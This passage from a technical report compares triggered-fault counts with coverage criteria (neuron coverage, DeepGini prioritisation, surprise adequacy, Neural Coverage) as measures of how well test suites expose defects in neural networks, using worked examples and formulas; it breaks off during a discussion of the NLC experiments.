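# Triggered-fault counts and coverage as measures of how well a test suite finds defects in AI models

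## Failing inputs, defects and what a test suite is meant to find

A neural network classifies images, translates text or steers a car using numerical weights that a training algorithm sets from examples. Developers can't tell from the weights where the network will go wrong, so they test it much as they test other software, by running it on a collection of inputs, called a test suite, and checking the outputs. Labelling the inputs costs money, so researchers have looked for a number that distinguishes good suites from poor ones. Two widely used measures are the triggered-fault count, which is the number of inputs in the suite on which the network gives a wrong answer, and coverage, which is the share of the network's internal behaviour that the suite exercises. This report examines whether either number shows that a suite will reveal a model's underlying defects.

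Suppose a network sorts photographs of buildings, and its training set happened to show castles under cloudy skies and palaces under clear ones, so the network learned to tell them apart by the sky. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an experiment that planted this shortcut using several hundred images labelled according to the weather. One tester builds suite A from photographs of castles in sunshine and gets 100 wrong answers, all from this one cause. Another builds suite B and gets five wrong answers from five causes: the sky, three kinds of building missing from the training data, and a training run that stopped too early. Suite A produces twenty times as many wrong answers, but the developer who has to repair the network learns of five causes from suite B and only one from suite A.

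A failing input is a single test input on which the model gives a wrong or unacceptable output. The test oracle is whatever determines that the output is wrong. For photographs it is usually a human label, and in other cases it is a rule or a second model that acts as judge. A defect is the underlying cause of failures, such as a training mistake, a gap in the data or a behaviour that somebody planted on purpose. The fault-revealing power of a suite is the share of the model's distinct defects that it exposes. If the building classifier has ten defects, of which suite A exposes one and suite B exposes five, A has a fault-revealing power of 10% and B of 50%. Somebody must already know about all ten defects to calculate these figures.

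A coverage criterion is a rule that lists what a test suite should exercise and measures how much of the list the suite has exercised. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from ordinary software, where the list might contain every statement in the program. The first such rule for networks was neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. A random baseline is a set of tests chosen or generated without the measure under study, and it is needed to tell whether the measure does better than chance.

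### What papers call a fault

Papers on testing networks often use the word "fault" for failing inputs and for defects alike. Kim and colleagues list several senses in circulation: adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model changes its answer), inputs that cause mispredictions, coding errors, and badly chosen training settings. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, use it for the root cause that many mispredictions share, which is the sense closest to "defect". The two suites for the building classifier come out like this:

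| What counts as a fault | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| A misprediction | 100 | 5 |
| An adversarial example | 0 | 0 |
| A mistake in training code or settings | 0 | 1 |
| A root cause shared by mispredictions | 1 | 5 |

The ranking of real suites can reverse in the same way. Kim and colleagues took the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and perturbed them with an adversarial method without changing any of the model's predictions. By construction, the perturbed suite contains no successful adversarial examples, so it scores zero on a count of them. When run against 101 mutants, which are models with deliberately introduced training mistakes, it exposed 46, while the unperturbed images exposed 44. The difference is too small to call the perturbed suite better, but that suite is clearly not worthless for finding defects.

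Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) give the fullest account of faults in the developer's sense in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They examined 1,059 items from GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, and identified 92 kinds of fault. They started from the premise that the code that builds a network can be free of bugs while the network still misbehaves, for example because of a misconfigured learning parameter or an unrepresentative training set. None of the faults in the taxonomy is an input. A report of 300 faults in the misprediction sense therefore can't be converted into a number of faults in the developer's sense, or the reverse, because the two counts measure different things.

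Researchers also disagree about whether a misprediction implies a defect. Aghababaeyan and colleagues say that it does. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a wrong answer is a failure but need not point to a bug, because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. Much depends on how one interprets the errors that remain after training. If a model is right 95% of the time, as its makers expected, it is not obvious that the other 5% of its answers reflect a defect that anyone could repair.

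The meaning of "fault" can shift within a single paper. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 methods for choosing test inputs. They define a fault as the root cause of mispredictions, but formalise fault detection as choosing the subset of a given size on which the model is least accurate, which is a goal about failing inputs. They also report the number of groups into which similar failing inputs fall, as an estimate of the number of defects. A method can do better than random selection on one figure and worse on the other. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), for example, picks inputs whose internal activations lie far from those of the training data. On a small classifier of film reviews, DSA's suites held on average 123 failing inputs out of 125, in 2 groups, while suites drawn at random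 held about 21 failing inputs in 4 groups. The group counts need some caution, since for one malware detector the same table gives several methods more groups of failing inputs than failing inputs, which is impossible.

### Why ordinary software has a unit of defect

In ordinary software, a developer eventually fixes the program, and the fix establishes what the defect was. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) explains why in a critique of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on many generated inputs to make it crash. A developer can fix a buffer overrun by adding a length check, which works for every input that is too long, including ones nobody has tried. If an input crashes the program before a fix but not after it, that input belongs to the bug that the fix addresses. Two inputs belong to the same bug if the same minimal fix stops both crashes.

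The researchers applied this rule to cxxfilt, a utility that decodes symbol names in C++ programs. They built 812 successive versions of its code and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all of the crashes. Three of the nine bugs each had more than 10,000 crashing inputs, and another bug had only two.

The rule takes work to apply because each patch must repair exactly one bug, as *UNIFUZZ* (2020) points out, and root causes are hard to analyse. In the cxxfilt study, the researchers had to split one batch of changes into five fixes. But the principle has become ordinary practice. *FuzzerAid* (2022) uses developers' patches to decide which bug a crash belongs to, and reports that two hours of fuzzing produced more than 2,000 crashes for some bugs and fewer than 100 for others. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*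 (2026) states that "a bug is not a failing input", counts each distinct crash signature once per trial, and checks the result against bugs with known identities.

A trained network rarely has anything equivalent. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, ask whether a misbehaving network can be said to contain a fault at all. People introduce faults into code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training, and its developers expect some of it. They argue that because nobody explicitly introduced the cause of the misbehaviour, nobody can catalogue it or put it in a benchmark.

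Repairing a model does not isolate the cause of its failures either. The usual repair is to retrain the network on more or better data, but the outcome is partly random. Retraining may not remove the unwanted behaviour, and it may spoil answers that were right before. It can also shift weights throughout the network, so if it corrects 100 failing inputs, they may have had one cause or thirty. By contrast, if adding a length check fixes 100 crashes, that is good evidence that they had a single cause. Sohn and colleagues built a more targeted tool that searches for new values for a few weights next to the output layer. It reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's most frequent confusion by 27.5%. This is useful as a stopgap, but removing about a quarter of one type of error does not establish which failures belong to the same defect.

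*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) attributes the difficulty to how such models are made. The training algorithm acts as the programmer, and the model is the program, which has to fit data points much as ordinary code has to pass its tests. This blurs the line between production code and test code, and makes it less clear what it means for a defect to have a location in the code.

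Some defects in AI models, however, are lines of code with known corrections. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version of PixelCNN, an image-modelling network, with four such mistakes: the wrong loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise), 10 passes through the training data where 75 were best, a layer setting of 32 where it should have been 64, and the wrong number of internal blocks. Even defects like these can be hard to count. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) compares buggy code with its repaired version, and has to assign several fault types to a single repair when the repair changes several elements of the model. It is also hard to tell which mistake produced a given bad output, because each one affects training as a whole.

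Without repairs to count, some researchers infer defects from the failures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues group similar failing inputs and assume that each group has its own cause, which they call an approximation. *Repurposing automated testing for ML software development and deployment*, a 2025 keynote at the software-testing conference ICST, describes a related approach in industry, in which engineers derive classes of defect from large volumes of system tests.

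### Finding defects, estimating failure rates and choosing training data

Developers also test for reasons that have little to do with finding defects. They may want to estimate how often the model will fail in use, or to decide which new examples to label and add to the training set. To estimate a failure rate, they need a suite that resembles the inputs the model will meet, including the ordinary ones that a tester looking for defects would mostly leave out. For retraining, they need examples that improve the model on data outside the suite, and finding many failing inputs does not guarantee that.

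Zhang and colleagues measured all three goals on the same suites. Over 22 classification settings, with suites of 50 to 200 inputs, DSA found the most failing inputs of any method, an average of 105 out of 125. The same suites gave the worst estimate of the model's accuracy among the 15 methods, off by 73 percentage points, because about 84% of their inputs fail while most of the models are right far more often than not. Random selection gave the best estimate, with an error of just under 2 points. Retraining on DSA's choices lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average, while a method based on a finer-grained version of neuron coverage raised it by 4.37 points. The models were small classifiers of digits, film reviews and Android apps, and none was a large language model, so the exact figures may not carry over. The conflict between finding failures and estimating their rate should, because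 a suite chosen to contain as many failures as possible will overstate how often the model fails.

A test suite's poor performance on one goal is therefore not evidence about its performance on another. For example, a suite may have exposed every defect in a model even if retraining on that suite helps little.

### When a number can stand in for defects

Developers seldom know all of a model's defects, so they want a substitute measure that they can compute. D(T) denotes the number of distinct defects that a suite T exposes, and m(T) denotes the substitute, whether a count of failing inputs or a coverage score. For m to be a valid proxy, D(T₁) should usually be greater than D(T₂) when m(T₁) is greater than m(T₂). This should also hold when T₁ and T₂ contain the same number of tests, so that m adds information beyond suite size.

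The requirement about size is easy to overlook. When a tester adds inputs to a suite, D cannot fall, because a defect that the suite has already exposed stays exposed. The count of failing inputs cannot fall either. Nor can coverage under a sound criterion, which Kim and colleagues treat as a basic property of any coverage criterion. All of these numbers therefore tend to rise together as a suite grows from 100 tests to 10,000, and they would do so even if coverage had no connection with defects. In such an experiment, the number of tests would also look like an excellent proxy for defects found, and counting tests does not require access to a network's neurons.

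A count can also mislead when it is used only to rank methods. In the cxxfilt experiment, the researchers compared two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, using AFL's own rule of thumb, which treats a crash as new when it takes a new path through the code. AFLFast was far ahead by that count (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but only slightly ahead in actual bugs per run, where the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.066). Across all runs, the number of crashing inputs was at best weakly correlated with the number of bugs. The experiment covers a single program, which is ordinary software, so it shows that a count can diverge from what it is meant to measure, but not how often this happens in neural networks. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* recommends code coverage only as a secondary measure, with bugs found always the primary one.

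Kim and colleagues give a reason to expect neural network coverage to rank test suites poorly. A broad suite of ordinary inputs may cover much of the network but expose no problems, and coverage would still rank it above a suite of only edge cases that exposes many problems but covers little.

Researchers who rely on triggered-fault counts treat each failing input as direct evidence that something is wrong, so they consider the suite with more failing inputs better. Those who rely on coverage growth, the rise in coverage as tests are added, hold that a suite cannot reveal a defect in behaviour it never exercises, so a test that raises coverage is worth having even if the model passes it. A third group would trust a suite or a measure only on its record against known defects, whose presence has been established independently of the suite. Kim and colleagues come close to this view, although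 neural networks do not yet have a comprehensive benchmark of real defects.

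## The case for counting triggered faults

Each failing input is a definite example of the model making a mistake. If a classifier labels a photograph of a castle as a palace, and a person can see that it is a castle, we can conclude that the model has failed on that input without assuming anything about how the network works. A coverage score is relevant to defects only if exercising more of the network makes defects more likely to appear, and that hypothesis needs its own evidence.

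Triggered faults are also easy to count, because a tester needs only the model's outputs and the correct answers. A tester can therefore count them even when the model runs on another company's servers. The count means the same thing for two networks with different designs, whereas 60% neuron coverage of a small network isn't obviously comparable with 60% of a large one.

The certainty of each failure depends on the test oracle. When the output is a number, the tester has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. For networks that predict a car's steering angle, Zhang and colleagues averaged the count over eleven error thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. Failures are even harder to identify in generated text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, tested two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125m, and treated an output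 as a failure if it had a low BLEU-2 score, which measures how many of its words and word pairs also occur in a reference text. A good sentence can share few words with the reference, so some of those outputs may not be real failures. The argument from certainty is therefore strongest for classifiers with reliable labels.

### Test prioritisation and DeepGini

Labels are usually the expensive part of testing a classifier. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that took more than 49,000 workers about nine years to label. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that several annotators typically check each label, and that fields such as medical diagnosis require specialists. A tester may have 10,000 unlabelled inputs and only enough money to label 500. Test prioritisation orders the inputs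 so that those the model will probably get wrong come first. The tester can then stop labelling at any point and still have spent the money well.

DeepGini orders inputs using only the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible classes. If these are p₁, p₂ and so on, the score of an input is

score = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

If two classes are drawn independently at random according to the model's probabilities, the score is the chance that they differ. It is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when the probability is spread evenly.

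Suppose a model sorts inputs into three classes. For input A it outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The squares of these numbers are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. For input B it outputs (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), where the squares add up to 0.66 and the score is 0.34. A has the higher score, so the tester labels it first. This ordering is a guess, since the model may be right about A and wrong about B, but the labels confirm each failure the tester finds.

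Researchers commonly grade an ordering by its average percentage of fault detection (APFD). For n tests, of which k fail at positions o₁ to oₖ in the order,

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₖ)/(kn) + 1/(2n).

If two of ten test inputs fail, APFD is 0.90 when those two run first, 0.10 when they run last and 0.50 on average for a random order. APFD weights every failing input equally, so it is a triggered-fault count that is also higher when failures are found early.

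On a classifier of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, DeepGini scored 0.984 on APFD, which Feng and colleagues rescaled so that a perfect order scores 1. Orderings based on coverage scored between 0.02 and 0.66, partly because coverage quickly reached a point where no further image could raise it. With one common setting of neuron coverage, 22 images achieved as much coverage as the whole set.

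DeepGini has held up well in the seven years since that result. Li and colleagues compared 22 existing methods in 18 settings with images and text, and found that newer and more elaborate ones had no consistent advantage over DeepGini and similar scores. Their own method, which also checks how far an input lies from the training examples of the predicted class, came first in 14 of the 18 settings. When half of the inputs came from adversarial attacks, DeepGini's APFD on three of the image sets fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, about what a random order would give. DeepGini relies on the model being unsure when it is wrong, but Liu and colleagues point out that networks can also be confident in wrong answers.

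### What the tester gets for a label

The economic argument for the count is simple enough to write as a formula. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, assume that each label costs c and each failing input is worth v to the tester. After T labels that have revealed F(T) failing inputs, the net value of testing is

V(T) = v·F(T) − c·T.

Another label is worth buying as long as the chance that it reveals a failing input exceeds c/v, where c is the cost of a label and v is the value of finding a failing input. If a label costs $1 and a failing input is worth $20, the tester should stop once that chance falls below 1 in 20.

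Shen and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier that fails on 1,196 of 10,000 test images. They labelled the images in DeepGini's order, and their rule stopped after 2,348 labels, which had revealed 945 failing inputs. At the prices above, the net value was $16,552, compared with $13,920 for labelling everything. The rule stopped too early, since waiting for 50 correct answers in a row would have yielded $18,272. It estimates the failure rate from the last 20 labels, so an estimate below 5% requires 20 correct answers in a row. Even if 10% of the remaining inputs fail, a run of 20 has about a one in eight chance of containing no failures.

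The formula assigns $20 to every sunlit castle that the model calls a palace, whether it is the first or the two-hundredth. This is reasonable if the tester can use each failing input separately, for instance as a check that later versions of the model must pass. But if the tester is paying to learn what is wrong with the model, the two-hundredth castle is worth much less than the first. The tester should then count the distinct defects exposed, and use F(T) only where it is a good substitute for that number.

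### When the count tracks the number of defects

Suppose that a tester draws n tests independently, always by the same method, and that a test triggers defect i with probability pᵢ. Suppose also that no input triggers two defects. The chance that a test fails is then the sum of the pᵢ, so n tests produce on average

n × Σpᵢ failing inputs.

A defect stays hidden only if all n tests miss it, which has probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The average number of defects that the suite exposes is therefore

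Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Each term of this sum has the same form as a standard formula, given in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023), for the chance that a random test suite produces at least one failure in an ordinary program.

Both averages rise with n. Take a model with one common defect, which 10% of random tests trigger, and nine rare ones, which 0.1% of tests trigger each:

| Random tests | Average failing inputs | Average defects exposed |
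|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 21.8 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 109 | 6.7 |
| 5,000 | 545 | 9.9 |

A tester who keeps using the same sampling method can therefore take a growing count as a sign of progress, but the two columns are far from proportional. At 200 tests, about 20 of the 21.8 failing inputs come from the common defect.

Suppose a second tester knows roughly what triggers the common defect and chooses 200 tests to trigger it, of which 160 fail. This suite has more than seven times as many failing inputs as the random one but exposes only one defect, compared with an average of 2.6 for the random suite. In the table, the failure count was a reliable guide to the number of defects exposed because every row used the same sampling method. Counts are comparable only when the suites sample failures in the same way, so that the defects have the same relative chances of appearing.

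This condition does not rule out prioritisation. If a method made every defect four times as likely to appear, 200 tests would produce about 87 failing inputs and expose about six defects, so the higher count would reflect more defects found. But a score like DeepGini's does not necessarily favour all defects equally. It ranks inputs by how uncertain the model is, so it puts off testing those that trigger confident errors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, DSA found many more failing inputs than random selection for the film-review classifier but fewer groups of them, which suggests that the imbalance can be large.

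Even under identical sampling, the number of failing inputs is a weak way to choose between two suites of the same size. If two testers each draw 200 random tests from the example, they expect the same number of failing inputs. Any difference is due to chance, mostly in how often their tests trigger the common defect. The correlation between the number of failing inputs and the number of defects exposed is only about 0.26.

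Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating test inputs as the animals and program behaviours, such as bugs, as the species. One of these methods, the Good–Turing estimator, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the sample size to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. In the example above, 200 random tests expose on average about 1.5 defects exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new defect is about 0.7%, which agrees with the true average. Testers who could tell which failures share a cause would learn more about the remaining defects from the one or two failures with a unique cause than from the total of 22. The estimate applies only to defects that the sampling method can reach.

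### From ordinary programs to current practice

People who test ordinary programs have long had a measure of the expected number of failures, the E-measure, but they seldom use it. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) reviewed 131 empirical studies of a technique that spreads random tests across the range of possible inputs. Only one study used the E-measure, while 73% used the number of tests needed to find the first failure. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) explains that testers normally stop when a program fails, fix the cause and then resume. A single bug is then unlikely to produce 200 failures. Both reviews also object that a higher count need not mean more distinct faults.

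People who test neural networks typically label a whole batch of inputs and retrain the model afterwards, if at all. This is closer to automated testing with a fixed number of tests, for which *VPP-ART* (2021) describes the E-measure as suitable. The count therefore fits the way people test networks better than the way they test programs. The objection about distinct faults applies at least as much to networks, and arguably more, because the tester doesn't remove the first cause before looking for the next.

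Most recent work on prioritisation still defines a fault as a misclassified input. Three papers from 2026, by Li and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, use this definition and justify it by the cost of labels. Two of them also score methods under a fixed labelling budget. Liu and colleagues look at the first 500 inputs in the order, while Li and colleagues divide the number of failing inputs selected by the largest number the tester could have found with that many labels. Sharing a definition also lets researchers compare a new method with several years of earlier ones on the same datasets.

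Papers often assume without argument that finding failing inputs means finding defects. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), for example, describes an earlier method as trying to uncover bugs by looking for inputs that the model is likely to misclassify. Liu and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that a method is less effective if the failing inputs it finds are all of one type, so they also count types, where a type is a pair of correct label and wrong label. On a classifier with 100 classes, their method found 374 types among the top 5% of inputs and DeepGini found 360. Counting types is an easy check on variety, but one defect can produce more than one type. For example, a network that tells castles from palaces by the sky will label sunlit castles as palaces and cloudy palaces as castles.

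Some researchers no longer compare methods by the number of triggered faults. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, call such comparisons "highly misleading" and count groups of similar failing inputs instead. Their results still give some support to the older practice, since on ImageNet DeepGini found at least as many groups as each of the other four existing methods at every budget.

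### Frequent failures and the people who meet them

Defenders of the count can also reply that the weight it gives to common defects is an advantage. In the example with ten defects, the common one causes 92% of all failures. Repairing only that defect reduces the failure rate from 10.9% to 0.9%, while repairing only the nine rare ones reduces it to 10%. Users would notice the first repair but probably not the second, yet under a measure that weights all defects equally, the second would count as nine tenths of the work.

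This argument supports counting failures only when the test suite resembles ordinary use. If the tests were chosen to make the model fail, the failures that are common in the suite may not be the ones users encounter.

The reply also assumes that failures are about equally harmful. Shen and colleagues allow for a higher value per failing input in safety-critical work, but within one round of testing every failing input has the same value. If a driving model often misjudges the steering angle by three degrees and very occasionally misses a pedestrian, most of the failures counted would be steering errors. Frequency in ordinary use is a particularly poor guide to the importance of a behaviour that somebody planted. If the trigger is a rare phrase, random tests will almost never contain it, but the person who planted the behaviour can use the phrase whenever they like.

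## The case for coverage growth

A test that the model passes adds nothing to a triggered-fault count, so if a model passes all 1,000 tests, the count is zero whether the tester tried 1,000 different situations or 1,000 near-copies of one photograph. Coverage is meant to distinguish these cases. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) traces the idea to ordinary programs, where a test has to execute the faulty logic before it can find the fault. Each test that raises coverage leaves one fewer unexercised place where a defect could be.

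Measuring coverage also requires no labels. The tester runs the inputs through the network and records the neurons' activations, so they can compare several collections of photographs before paying anyone to label them. However, most coverage criteria require access to the neurons, which a failure count does not.

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) also argues that coverage matters when suites are the same size. A coverage criterion divides the possible inputs into groups that put the software into different internal states. A hundred tests spread over many groups should have a better chance of finding diverse defects than a hundred from one group.

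A test suite must exercise a behaviour to find its defects, but exercising it doesn't always reveal them. If a program divides by a number that the user types in, a test with the number five runs the faulty line without showing that zero crashes it. The classifier that tells castles from palaces by the sky has the same problem. A castle under clouds and a palace in sunshine may together activate every neuron that responds to skies, and the network labels both correctly. Only an unusual combination, such as a castle in sunshine, exposes the defect. The case for coverage therefore also depends on a criterion being able to describe behaviour finely enough for such combinations to count as uncovered until the suite tests them.

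### From code coverage to DeepXplore

Some standards for ordinary software require test coverage. Ma and colleagues cite a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality, meaning that the tests must execute every statement at least once. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, cite the avionics standard DO-178C, which requires a stricter criterion called MC/DC. When a program makes a decision based on several conditions, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision on its own.

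Code coverage criteria fail for neural networks because the code that runs a network does much the same thing for every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage in most of the systems tested but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so the paper proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed statements.

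They explained the idea with two examples. The first is a program with a bug that appears only when the input equals one particular number, which random tests will almost never include. The second is a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Suppose the network mistakes a red nose for part of a car. Random photographs rarely contain red noses, so ordinary testing will probably miss the mistake.

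However, neuron coverage would also miss it, because this measure counts neurons one at a time. An ordinary face and a red car are enough to cover both neurons without a clown. For this reason, several later criteria are meant to record combinations of neurons.

The DeepXplore tool takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input step by step, both to make the networks disagree and to activate neurons that have been inactive so far. A disagreement means that at least one network is probably wrong, so it serves as the test oracle. Across 15 networks, the tool found thousands of wrong behaviours, including a driving network that turned left correctly in one image but steered into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker. On average, its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. Because the tool also searched directly for disagreements,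 these results don't show how much coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues warned that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors. They wanted both goals because searching only for disagreements might keep finding errors with the same root cause.

### How the main criteria work

A layer of three neurons is enough to show how the criteria differ. Suppose the training set has only two photographs: a castle, for which the neurons output (4, 0, 0), and a palace, for which they output (0, 4, 2). The training range is then 0 to 4 for the first two neurons and 0 to 2 for the third. A tester runs three tests:

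| Test | Neuron outputs | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 0) | castle |
| B | (3, 0, 0) | castle |
| C | (0, 4, 5) | palace |

**Neuron coverage** depends on a threshold t that the tester chooses:

NC = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons).

With t = 2, tests A and B activate only the first neuron, so coverage is 1/3. Test C activates the other two and raises coverage to 3/3. Coverage depends heavily on the design of the network. Byun and colleagues point out that some networks pass each neuron's output through a sigmoid function, which is always above zero. With a threshold of zero, a single input covers nearly every neuron in such a network. A network that uses the tanh function, which ranges from −1 to 1, would have much lower coverage on the same test.

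**k-multisection neuron coverage**, from Ma and colleagues, divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections:

KMNC = (sections that at least one test reaches) / (k × all neurons).

With k = 2, test A reaches the upper section of the first neuron and the lower sections of the other two, for a coverage of 3/6. Test B reaches the same sections. Test C adds the lower section of the first neuron and the upper section of the second, which raises coverage to 5/6. Its output of 5 on the third neuron lies outside the training range and reaches no section. A test that stays within the training ranges reaches exactly one section per neuron, so on its own it scores 1/k. As Feng and colleagues noted, almost all single tests therefore have the same score, so a tester cannot use it to decide which input to label first.

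**Neuron boundary coverage** counts the outputs that fall outside the training range, which Ma and colleagues call corner cases:

NBC = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × all neurons).

Test C pushes the third neuron above its range, so the score is 1/6. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also describes strong neuron activation coverage, which counts only the upper side and gives 1/3. Definitions vary between papers, so two papers can report different figures for the same suite under the same metric name. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), for example, counts a neuron as multisection-covered only if the tests reach all of its sections, which would change the 5/6 above to 2/3.

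**Top-k neuron coverage** looks at which neurons are the most active in their layer:

TKNC = (neurons among the k highest in their layer on at least one test) / (all neurons).

With k = 1, the first neuron is highest for tests A and B and the third is highest for test C, so adding test C raises the score from 1/3 to 2/3. A related criterion counts top-k patterns, which are the distinct combinations of most active neurons. The three tests produce two such patterns. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists other ways to record combinations, such as counting groups of neurons within a layer or paths across layers.

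**Surprise coverage** starts from surprise adequacy, which scores how unusual a test is compared with the training data. The distance-based version, DSA, is a ratio:

DSA = a / b,

where a is the distance from the test's neuron outputs to those of the nearest training example in the predicted class, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest one in another class. The castle and palace in the training set are 6 apart. Tests A and B are each 1 away from the castle, so their DSA is 1/6, or about 0.17. Test C is 3 away from the palace, which gives 0.5. A likelihood-based version, LSA, instead estimates how improbable the neuron outputs are given the training data.

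Surprise adequacy has no upper limit. As Kim and colleagues explain, it becomes a coverage criterion only once the tester sets bounds and splits the interval between them into buckets:

SC = (buckets that contain at least one test) / (all buckets).

With five equal buckets between 0 and 1, tests A and B fall into the first and test C falls into the third, so the score is 2/5.

| Criterion | After A | After B | After C |
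|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| k-multisection, k = 2 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 5/6 |
| Boundary | 0/6 | 0/6 | 1/6 |
| Strong activation | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Top-k, k = 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Surprise (DSA), five buckets | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |

Coverage doesn't grow under any criterion when the tester adds B. After C, neuron coverage is at its maximum, but boundary coverage is still very low.

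Input distribution coverage ignores the tested network's neurons. A separate model compresses each input into a few numbers that describe its features, and the criterion measures how many combinations of feature values the suite includes. Byun and colleagues define a close relative, manifold combination coverage, which splits each of d features into k ranges:

MCC = (combinations of ranges that contain at least one test) / kᵈ.

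Two features with ten ranges each give 100 combinations. If one feature happened to describe the sky and another the type of building, a sunlit castle would be its own combination, though the compression may not pick out those features. Retraining the tested network doesn't change the coverage score, and a tester can generate an example from an empty combination to see what is missing.

Many of these criteria are still in use. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combined neuron coverage and its variants, surprise adequacy and input distribution coverage in one tool, partly because practitioners in a recent interview study had found the separate research prototypes hard to use.

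### Neural Coverage

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off in how finely a coverage criterion divides a model's behaviour. A few inputs cover everything if the criterion is too coarse, but one that is too fine takes a huge number of inputs to cover, many of which trigger nearly the same decision.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, report two extremes in coverage of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The CIFAR-10 training images alone reached 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2. When the researchers instead counted patterns of the ten most active neurons, each of the 10,000 test images produced a new pattern. The pattern count therefore equaled the number of tests and added no information beyond the suite's size.

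Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which they presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023, to avoid thresholds and sections altogether. It measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons spread and how they vary together. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each neuron, compute the variance of its output over the tests.
2. For each pair of neurons in a layer, compute the covariance, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.
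3. Arrange these numbers in a covariance matrix, add up their absolute values (the matrix's L1 norm, as the paper uses the term), and divide by m², where m is the number of neurons in the layer.
4. Add the results for all layers.

As a formula,

NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|.

For the three tests in the example, the covariance matrix is 1/9 times

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
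| Neuron 1 | 26 | −23 | −35 |
| Neuron 2 | −23 | 26 | 35 |
| Neuron 3 | −35 | 35 | 50 |

The absolute values in the table add up to 288, so the norm is 288/9 = 32. Dividing by 3² gives an NLC of about 3.56. NLC would be 0 with test A alone and 0.11 with A and B, so it increases when B is added, unlike the criteria in the earlier table. In practice, the calculation can start from the covariances in the training data, so that the score measures what the tests add.

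NLC is also fast to compute. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet50, it took 4.4 seconds, while neuron coverage took 2.3 seconds and DSA-based surprise coverage took 432.5 seconds because it has to compare each test with the whole training set.

### What the NLC experiments found

Yuan and colleagues first asked whether coverage reflects how varied a test suite is. They compared the ordinary test set with two artificial ones, both made by adding faint random noise to copies of 100 test images. One had as many images as the ordinary set, and the other had ten times as many. They assumed that the ordinary set was the most diverse and should score highest, followed by the larger artificial set. Kim and colleagues dispute this ranking.

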